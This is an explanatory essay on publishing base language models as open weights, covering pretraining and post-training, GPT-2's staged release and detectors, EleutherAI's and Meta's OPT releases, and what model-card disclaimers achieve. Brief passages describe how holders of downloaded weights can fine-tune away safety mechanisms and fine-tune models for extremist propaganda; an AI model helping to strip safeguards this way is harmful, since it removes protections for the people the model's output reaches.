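# Releasing base models as open weights: what it discloses and what disclaimers can do

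## What a base model is and what publishing one makes visible

A base model is a language model that has been through only pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Most people never use one. The assistants in chat products are tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This second stage is called post-training. Many companies keep their base models private, but since OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019, some developers have let anyone download theirs, usually with a notice that the model may state falsehoods, may produce harmful text and is not ready for use. How much such a release reveals depends on what pretraining and post-training each contribute to the finished assistant.

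### Pretraining and post-training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) has the formal version: a model is a distribution $p_\theta(x)$ over strings $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the learnable parameters, or weights, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss on a large corpus. For a string of $T$ tokens that loss is

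$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to the token that came next, the loss at that position is about 0.69. If it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. This objective favours likely text, whether or not it is true or helpful, including falsehoods that many web pages repeat.

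Pretraining a current system takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey that over 100 experts helped prepare. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces the base model, which contains a broad range of information and can use the languages, formats and styles in its training text.

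Post-training turns a base model into something that responds to a user. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. OpenAI used both methods to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of today's assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote sample answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output a person would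 prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to score well with the reward model.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful language, but bias hardly changed. When told to be as biased as possible, however, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Instruction tuning makes a model easier to direct for bad purposes as well as good ones, so a base model is not necessarily the more dangerous of the two.

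Post-training took far less computation than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one such unit is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second) and the reinforcement learning took 60, roughly 0.1% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reasonably infers that post-training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out by prompting.

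That inference is weaker now because, as Bengio and colleagues report, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, depend on both. A base model published in 2026 therefore probably has a smaller share of its tuned version's capabilities than GPT-3 did in 2022, though nobody has a clean way to measure this.

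### One request, put three ways

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four similar requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth for everyone to see.

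GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction, though it looks like a malfunction. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that training data contains lists of questions, so after one such request, another is a likely next line. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." Even people who report on base models can misread their output. The same article describes GPT-3 as explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang to the child, but the published sample contains no explanations.

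In few-shot prompting, a user puts finished examples before a request. For example, the user might write a request to explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue, followed by a two-sentence answer, then do the same for volcanoes and magnets, and end with a request to explain the moon landing, leaving the answer blank. The most likely continuation is a short answer about the Moon in simple words. The user has changed only the text that the model continues, not its weights.

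Studies differ on how far few-shot prompting can take a base model. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report that base models tend to respond to a bare question by repeating it, adding further questions, supplying background, or giving a rambling or unhelpful answer. They then tested one fixed prompt, with a general instruction and three examples in the polished style of a chat assistant, on 1,000 requests from existing datasets. With that prompt, base models matched or beat two tuned models of the time, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had found a less favorable result for prompting, as their contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. The two studies used different base models, graders and styles of example, so their results can both be correct. Few-shot prompting closes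 a good part of the gap between base and tuned models, and how much depends on who writes the prompt.

Lin and colleagues also compared the base and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests, and at each position they checked how the untuned Llama-2-7b ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's top choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style and caution, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". They conclude from this that the knowledge in an assistant's answers comes mostly from pretraining.

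The percentages somewhat overstate how closely the base model matches the tuned model. At every position, the base model was given the tuned model's answer so far, so it never had to begin an answer itself, and the differences were largest at the beginning. A single early token can determine whether the model explains or refuses, so changing a small share of tokens can greatly change its behavior. With a published base model, outsiders can see the text that would have followed if the refusal had never started.

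### What a developer publishes

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. The base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, and chat and reasoning models are later checkpoints, often from the same family. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, recommends the base checkpoint for custom fine-tuning (further training on one's own data), studying a model's internal representations and plain text continuation, and a tuned checkpoint for ordinary chat.

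A model has open weights when the public can download its trained parameters. Journalists and companies often call this "open source", but Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two because most developers who release weights withhold the training code and data. Meta releases its Llama models with code to run them, under a restrictive licence. The BigScience research project released BLOOM's weights, data and code, under a licence that still limits use.

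A model card and a licence normally accompany the weights. The model card describes the intended uses, test results and known limitations, and contains most of the warnings. The licence sets the legal terms. It may disclaim liability and include use restrictions, which forbid named uses. Unlike a warning in a model card, which is a request, a use restriction gives the developer a ground for legal action, at least on paper.

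Publishing weights also gives the general public less access than the word "open" suggests. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, meaning the practical ability to use what a developer has released. Running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at reduced precision, and twelve at the original precision with the longest prompts the model accepts. At about $25,000 each, the processors cost $200,000 to $300,000, not counting servers. The paper's estimates are for the tuned version, but a base model of the same size needs the same hardware. People without this hardware have to wait for a hosting company to offer the model, or rely on reports from those who can run it.

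### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, limit the rate of requests, cut off an abusive customer, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching access to capability, lists these controls and argues against open weights at the frontier because the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Whoever holds that copy can fine-tune it, strip out its safety mechanisms, connect it to tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

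A published model can be copied within hours. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a tuned model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. Several people had already downloaded it, and copies were all over the internet by the time 404 Media published *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users. Removal does not stop a determined person who has a copy or knows someone with one. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot ensure that anyone installs a correction.

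The important decisions therefore come before publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) singles out the choice of release channel, which can be gradual or limited to researchers, and the documentation published with the weights. Few technical precautions are available for a base model because it has not yet been post-trained to refuse requests, so developers are mostly left with the choice of training data. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material before training can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

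Whether a release should worry anyone depends on its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what existing models and other technologies already made possible. Defenders of open release rely on this measure, and it is fair for a single model. But Bengio and colleagues warn that each release can add an acceptable amount of risk over the one before while the total grows large.

### The claim about disclosure, and the work of a notice

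One argument for publishing base weights is that releasing a model before post-training shows the public what it can do. This assumes that pretraining produces the model's abilities and post-training mostly governs which of them users see. If so, refusals and a uniform polite style hide much of what the weights contain from people who use only the tuned assistant, and outsiders need the base model to check. Samyak Jain and colleagues put this premise strongly in 2023, writing that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which further fine-tuning can undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting the passage.

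Some developers of base models doubt that outsiders would learn much from them. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes a multilingual open model, says that it is hard to judge a base model's quality by interacting with it, because it has not learned basic skills such as answering questions. For that reason, Lucie-7B's developers also published two tuned versions to illustrate what the base could become. A success also tells outsiders more about a base model than a failure does. If someone gets it to write working code, it has that ability. If nobody does, the prompts may have been poor, or the ability may appear only after post-training. Publishing a base model therefore reveals the most to people with the hardware and skill to draw abilities out, and about abilities that come from pretraining. It reveals the least to casual users, who may type in a question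 and get more questions back.

The notice published with the weights can inform readers, steer users and shift responsibility, and a single sentence can attempt all three. For example, the common warning that a model may produce false statements informs readers if it tells them something about the model they would otherwise have missed. It steers users if they then act differently, such as by checking the output or keeping the raw model out of a product. It shifts responsibility if, after some harm, a court, a regulator or the public blames the person who used the model instead of the developer who published it. Success at one of these is no evidence of success at another. A general warning may teach nobody anything and change no one's behavior, but still help the developer's lawyers. How much it helps them is an open question, since Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should be accountable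 when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

Judging a particular release requires knowing which checkpoint the developer published, whether the data, the code and a tuned version came with it, and whether the pretraining text already contained instruction data, which would make the "base" label misleading. It also requires knowing what the notice contained and which of the three purposes its wording served. Finally, it requires knowing what research needed the weights, what models others built on them, what misuse was documented, and whether the developer tried to enforce the terms.

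## GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of a model in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and in the same post declined to publish the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. It had no post-training, so in today's terms it was a base model. OpenAI published the full weights nine months later, after releasing three smaller versions. This approach became known as staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller or more restricted versions first, watches for harm, and then decides whether to release the full model.

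### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI published only the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (OpenAI first announced 117 million and later corrected the count). It held back the weights of the larger models, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media content, spam and phishing. OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

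OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the larger models. It called the decision to withhold them an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In the notes accompanying the code, it added only that it was still considering releasing them.

OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in May, when it published the 355-million-parameter model and added an explanation to the February post. It argued that this model carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest one but a substantially lower risk than the full model, and that many groups could already train something comparable. It also pointed to the good uses people had found for the small model. OpenAI shared the two larger models with partners in AI and security. For the public, it released a dataset of outputs from all four sizes, with about 250,000 samples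 for each model and sampling setting, so outsiders could study text from models they could not run. MIT Technology Review reported the May announcement as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which seems right. In November OpenAI wrote of its "original staged release plan", but the February post contains no plan to release anything larger.

The August release, of a model with 774 million parameters, has the thinnest justification. OpenAI cited the two earlier releases and the research since then, but two of its three main findings, that readers found GPT-2's text convincing and that detectors were not good enough, were reasons against releasing a larger model. OpenAI wrote that the results on readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". Its third finding concerned other developers. OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had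 yet published a model of the full size. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had each decided against releasing their large GPT-2-style models. But Nvidia had by then trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was holding back.

In November OpenAI released the full model and gave several reasons. Researchers could use the weights to build better detectors. Readers had found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million model's. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had also released larger models since August, so further delay would have protected little. OpenAI said it had kept to its stages anyway so that the field could study a complete staged release.

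### What OpenAI and its partners measured

The delay gave four outside groups time to study the 774-million-parameter model and the full model before both were public. OpenAI collected results in its posts and in a longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which it revised in November.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University studied whether people believe GPT-2's text. In results that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and periodically picked some to show to readers, imitating a real disinformation campaign, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output. For the November release, Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from different model sizes, and each size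 received a score out of 10.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The number of parameters roughly doubled at each of the last two steps, but the score rose by 0.65 and then by only 0.19. OpenAI called the last increase marginal and took it as a reason to release the full model, which is fair if the concern is one person reading one article. Someone producing propaganda in bulk would care more about how many attempts a usable article takes, and a survey of finished articles does not measure whether the larger model reduces that number. In February, OpenAI had estimated that the full model gave reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit and did worse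 on technical ones.

Researchers at the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested deliberate misuse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from anarchists, Marxists, jihadists and white supremacists, and found that it could then write propaganda for each of these ideologies. This is the finding that bears most directly on open weights, because anyone with a downloaded copy can fine-tune it in the same way. It is less informative about marginal risk, because extremists already write propaganda and the experiment did not show that a real group would gain anything by using a model instead.

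OpenAI could not detect GPT-2's text as reliably as it needed to. In August it reported that machine-learning detectors had accuracies in the low to mid 90s, and that fine-tuning the language model lowered them further. For November it built a better detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell the full GPT-2's output from the web text that GPT-2 had learned from. This detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect. Detectors trained on a larger model's output were more accurate and more robust, which gave OpenAI an argument for publishing the full weights.

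OpenAI judged 95% accuracy too low for a detector used alone, and thought a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector classifies both kinds with 95% accuracy. It catches 95 of the machine-written articles but also flags 495 that people wrote, so most of what it flags is human-written. At 99.9%, it catches practically all 100 and wrongly flags about ten. OpenAI therefore wanted people to combine detectors with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as information about the account that posted a text. It also published its detector, acknowledging that this would help adversaries evade it.

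OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2. It found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat.

### The GPT-2 model card

OpenAI's warnings grew along with the releases. In February, the notes published with the code contained one warning, that samples were "unfiltered and may contain offensive content". OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, but described this as a research problem. By the end of the staged release, OpenAI warned in its *gpt-2* repository that nobody understood the models' worst-case behaviour well, that the training text contained biases and factual errors which the models had probably absorbed, and that the models' errors were often subtle enough for a quick reader to miss. It also advised users to label samples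 as synthetic before spreading them widely.

The best-known sentence from the release is in the model card, where OpenAI wrote that it did not support uses that require the text to be true, because large language models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction". Developers have given this warning since they began publishing such models, and later versions vary in wording but usually include the word "hallucination".

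The GPT-2 disclaimer is better than many that followed. It gives a reason for the model's errors that a newcomer in 2019 might not have guessed, which is that the model has no separate step that checks whether a sentence is true. It also tries to steer users away from a class of applications. Less openly, it shifts responsibility to deployers, because OpenAI recommended against putting GPT-2 into systems that interact with people unless the deployers first studied the biases relevant to their use. OpenAI's own probes for gender, racial and religious bias found no statistically significant difference between the two largest models, so it advised similar caution with every size.

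Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, which hosts the smallest model, reprints this part of the card and adds a demonstration of the bias. Hugging Face staff gave the model the opening "The White man worked as a", and the five completions included a plumber, a journalist and a bus conductor. When they changed "White" to "Black", the five included a police sergeant and a car salesman, but also a slave and a "man-eating monster". Anyone can repeat this test with the published weights, and it probably tells a reader more about the bias than OpenAI's general statement does. The staff also warn that fine-tuned versions will inherit the bias.

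None of these notices bound anyone. In February the code carried the MIT licence, which forbids no particular use. OpenAI did not report in its follow-up posts whether users labelled their samples or ran the bias studies. It had worried in February about people passing off synthetic text as human, and those people are the least likely to add a label because a developer asked. Hugging Face counted about 10 million downloads of the smallest GPT-2 in one recent month, so the card has had many potential readers, but how many read it is unknown.

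### Hype, open science and the replications

Much of the academic reaction in February 2019 was hostile. Howard (2019), a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, summarised it a day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Many researchers in language processing held that GPT-2 was nothing special and did not deserve news coverage, and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. Howard also noted that AI researchers usually shared trained models openly, so OpenAI was breaking with custom as well as claiming that the model could be dangerous.

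OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its predecessor, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. That partly supports the complaint that the model was nothing special, but its results were new. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common-sense reasoning about what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7% without any training for the task. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%.

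The more serious objection was about evidence. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results, and François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, was among the critics. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticized it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. This criticism was fair in February, when OpenAI had published hand-picked samples, a list of imaginable abuses, and a model one-twelfth the size of the one it was worried about.

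OpenAI also had defenders. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, addressed the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier without disaster. It argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), written by a former OpenAI intern who disclosed the connection, said the episode held a crucial lesson for the field about handling potential misuse.

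OpenAI admitted doubt in its reply to critics and compared AI to biotechnology and cybersecurity. It wrote that those fields had long debated responsible publication and that AI researchers would eventually have to do the same. The later partner studies, output dataset and detector were a stronger answer, because a publicity stunt would not have needed them. OpenAI still got the publicity, and the record cannot settle how much it wanted it.

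Meanwhile other people were rebuilding GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student who later helped found EleutherAI, trained his own version with 1.5 billion parameters in mid-2019 and announced that he would publish it, but then changed his mind. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, he admitted that he had evaluated the model badly and that it was much weaker than OpenAI's. He measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2's perplexity was 8.63 and his model's was 109.47. Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed its paper as closely as he could, but differences in the training setup were enough to make his model much worse. He kept the weights private despite the model's weakness because he thought someone might use them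 as a shortcut to a better model.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University, reported a more successful replication of the full model, carried out by two master's students with no experience in language modelling. Its perplexities were similar to the original's on most datasets. The group adapted code from Grover, the Allen Institute team's model, and reconstructed the training data by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They published both the weights and the dataset. OpenAI had never released its dataset in full. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it was not, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting the text they generate.

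The Brown weights appeared between OpenAI's August and November releases. From then on, anyone could get a model of roughly GPT-2's quality, and OpenAI's delay restricted only the original. AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, infers that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could also have replicated GPT-2. Leahy's failure is weak evidence against this. The details OpenAI left out of its paper kept one capable imitator from reproducing the model, but they would probably not have stopped a second attempt.

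### What the delay could and could not show

Staged release can supply useful evidence when a larger model's dangers resemble a smaller one's. If people had flooded forums with spam from the 124-million-parameter model, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to stop, and it wrote in August that misuse or a partner's findings could still change its plans. But the lack of observed misuse has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, as OpenAI seemed to believe, since it expected misuse to become more likely as output became more reliable. The delay may have kept the best version away from people who would have misused it. Or misuse may have gone unnoticed, since a detector that needs help from metadata is poorly suited to finding it. There was also no equivalent model released all at once for comparison.

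OpenAI's posts never specified a result, such as a credibility score or a detection rate, that would keep the full model private. In May the company listed the factors it weighed, including ease of use, the likely timing of replications, demand for good uses and evidence of abuse. Its partners showed that fine-tuning for propaganda worked and that detection was inadequate, but OpenAI still released the model. It may have weighed all this correctly, but an outsider cannot tell whether the process could have ended in a decision not to publish.

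Most of the informative work came from private sharing. The Middlebury and Cornell researchers could examine the full model because OpenAI gave it to them before the public had it, and this would have been possible without any intermediate public releases. The public releases led to ordinary uses, including a website where anyone could try the models, a code-completion tool, and several research projects on detection and dialogue. These uses gave OpenAI some idea of who wanted the models and why.

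OpenAI chose its partners, which is a weakness if the aim is independent scrutiny. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, recommended outside audits during a staged release and suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

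With hindsight the danger looks overstated, at least for a model of this size. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) noted that by 2024 training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20, and much larger models were openly available. He quotes an essay by Jack Clark, who had signed the February 2019 post and had since moved to the AI company Anthropic. Clark thinks that well-founded predictions of AI risks tend to come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity, which is a big problem when they use those predictions to justify policy in the present. He still supports the post's recommendation that governments monitor the effects and capabilities of AI more systematically.

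### GPT-3 and a looser meaning

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an interface to its own servers and kept the weights private, partly because this made it easier to respond to misuse. Customers could send prompts to what was still a base model, but they could not inspect the parameters or keep a copy. EleutherAI formed partly in response. OpenAI did not publish another open-weight language model until 2025.

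The term "staged release" stayed in use but took on a broader meaning. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines it as releasing a system gradually over a predetermined time, with gaps for research and for monitoring malicious use. Its main example is GPT-2, although OpenAI worked out that timetable as it went along. The other example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In 2022, Stability AI offered a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

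For models that stay on a company's servers, "staged release" now covers almost any cautious launch. A developer may begin with a weaker version, admit a small group of users, or switch off features such as fine-tuning for a while. If something goes wrong, it can withdraw access. OpenAI could not do this with GPT-2 in 2019, because anyone who had downloaded the 355-million-parameter model in May could still run it in November.

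## EleutherAI and OPT-175B, base models published for study

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so researchers outside a few companies had no comparable model whose internals they could study. EleutherAI and Meta set out to provide one. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. It published GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in early 2022. In May 2022, Meta released OPT, a family of base models with up to 175 billion parameters, built to match GPT-3. EleutherAI let anyone download its models, while Meta limited access to its largest one to researchers who applied.

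### EleutherAI's case for publishing

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), by Connor Leahy, gives the group's reasons for publishing its models. Leahy, who had kept his own copy of GPT-2 private two years earlier, argued that comparable models already existed, that well-funded groups could build them anyway, and that safety researchers needed weights to study.

Leahy pointed out that GPT-3 was already in use and nothing catastrophic had happened. He concluded that models of its size were not "world-endingly dangerous", and that researchers should study them before more dangerous ones arrived. GPT-3's record is weaker evidence than this suggests, because OpenAI controlled access to the model, and one that anyone can run unsupervised might have a worse record. A model can also be useful for fraud or harassment without threatening the world. But EleutherAI's models were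 much smaller than GPT-3, and the largest comparable model already public had 13 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that their model beat that 13-billion-parameter model on 22 of 32 evaluations and lost on four. Releasing GPT-NeoX-20B therefore probably added little risk.

Leahy argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". He listed six similar projects at other organisations, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Huawei's PanGu-α, and cited an OpenAI estimate that its lead over replications was six months at best. He wrote that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, just about anyone could.

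That last claim goes too far. The volunteers trained GPT-NeoX-20B on 96 high-end Nvidia processors provided by CoreWeave, a cloud company, and the model still had only about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. Most people who might misuse a language model could not do the same. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects to open models in general because they let malicious groups skip the cost of building a model and give them something to fine-tune for scams, disinformation and phishing. Leahy's reply was that the most dangerous 1% of actors cause more than 99% of the damage and can afford their own models, so withholding weights would stop only people who do little of the harm. The disagreement depends mainly on this argument, and he gave no evidence for the figures. They are plausible for state propaganda but much less so for fraud, where many small operators can together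 do a lot of damage.

The strongest argument for releasing weights is that it enables research. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the weights. Leahy added that some effects worth studying, such as the gains from few-shot prompting, become noticeable only in large models. Black and colleagues could point to work that earlier releases had made possible, including studies of how models memorise their training text and a method for locating and editing facts inside a GPT model. They admitted that publishing weights might also speed up research on making models more capable, but judged that the benefits outweighed that risk.

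They were less convincing about people who wanted to keep models private. They wrote that such people wanted to stop others from using language models while continuing to use them themselves, and that this position should not be taken seriously. But a company that controls access can respond to abuse, which gives it a reason to treat its own use differently. Their better point was that governments and companies rich enough to train large models are far more likely than a random individual to cause large-scale harm.

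EleutherAI did not argue that every model should be public. Leahy wrote that the group would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. Black and colleagues wrote that their case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B depended on the circumstances of that release. A quadrillion parameters is 50,000 times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, and neither Leahy nor Black and colleagues said at what size between the two a release would stop being justified. A developer with a model near the frontier therefore cannot simply apply the same argument.

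### What came with GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI's model cards were blunter than OpenAI's card for GPT-2. The GPT-J card told readers never to depend on the model for factually accurate output, because the most likely next token is often not the most accurate one. It also warned that the model might produce offensive text because its training data contained plenty of it. Both EleutherAI cards stated that the model was not a product and should not be deployed to people without supervision. A later version of the GPT-J card added that the model would not respond to prompts as ChatGPT does. This is probably the most useful warning for newcomers, who by then would have expected a chatbot.

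The licence was permissive, so the warnings were only advice. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum known for racist content, and used bots to post the resulting model's output there. This was the kind of unsupervised contact with people that the card ruled out. Hugging Face cut off access to Kilcher's model, but GPT-J stayed available to anyone who wanted to do the same.

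Besides the weights, EleutherAI published the training code, checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps of the 150,000-step training run, and the dataset, called the Pile, which contains over 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. Black and colleagues also disclosed a coding mistake that they had noticed too late to restart training. The mistake gave the model a slightly different internal structure from the one they intended, though small experiments suggested that this made no difference to performance.

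The open data matters for judging whether GPT-NeoX-20B is a pure base model. The Pile includes pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, already formatted as questions and answers. The model had therefore seen many examples of a question followed by an answer before anyone fine-tuned it. Black and colleagues pointed this out and said that nobody had yet studied the effects systematically. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering these examples without access to the data.

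The release also corrected an earlier finding, based only on tests of GPT-3, that few-shot prompting did not improve scores on a large test of academic knowledge. Black and colleagues found that both GPT-NeoX-20B and Meta's earlier FairSeq models improved substantially with five examples. They took this as a warning against drawing conclusions from a single model, which is hard to avoid when only one large model is available.

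### OPT-175B and its logbook

Meta published OPT in nine sizes. Anyone could download the models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, but the 175-billion-parameter version was available only on request, under a non-commercial licence, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explained in *OPT* that Meta wanted researchers to measure the model's limitations before broader commercial deployment. Meta also wanted to spare them from training their own copy because of the carbon emissions. The paper estimated that training OPT-175B had emitted 75 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 500 for GPT-3.

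Zhang and colleagues gave specific warnings about OPT-175B because they had measured its problems. The model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, showed more stereotyped associations in almost every category of one bias test, and easily got stuck repeating itself. When given an instruction, it tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. They called the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and said they had left out known remedies for toxicity because they aimed to replicate GPT-3.

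OPT-175B was also better than GPT-3 at recognising hate speech. Zhang and colleagues suspected that unmoderated Reddit discussions in the training data had caused both results by making the model more familiar with abuse. But they had tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, and could not rule out that OpenAI had added safety controls to the original model, which could also explain the gap in detection. Researchers who test a published base model know which weights they are testing.

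Meta's documentation was less careful about the people in the data. The paper includes a datasheet, a standard questionnaire about where training data came from. Asked whether the dataset relates to people, Meta answers in one section that some documents do, such as news articles. In a later section, it answers "No" to the same question and marks the questions about notice and consent as not applicable.

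The most unusual part of the release was the logbook, the team's day-to-day record of the training run. It showed the problems the developers had while making the model, whereas a model card describes only the finished model, including its weaknesses. Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 Nvidia processors. Over two months, the engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware faults and took more than 100 machines out of service. They estimated over 70 automatic restarts as well.

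The loss also sometimes shot up during training instead of falling. The engineers would then go back to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights) and continue. They also tried a different training algorithm, abandoned it when progress stalled, and changed software versions partway through. Zhang and colleagues explained that developers usually omit such details because testing each change separately would require far more computation. The published weights therefore result from a series of improvised decisions whose individual effects are unknown.

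The record also gives a more realistic idea of the emissions from developing a model. The figure of 75 tons covers a single model, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that the total was about twice as high including preliminary experiments, smaller comparison models and downtime. An outsider estimating emissions from the model's size and the amount of data would miss these additional emissions.

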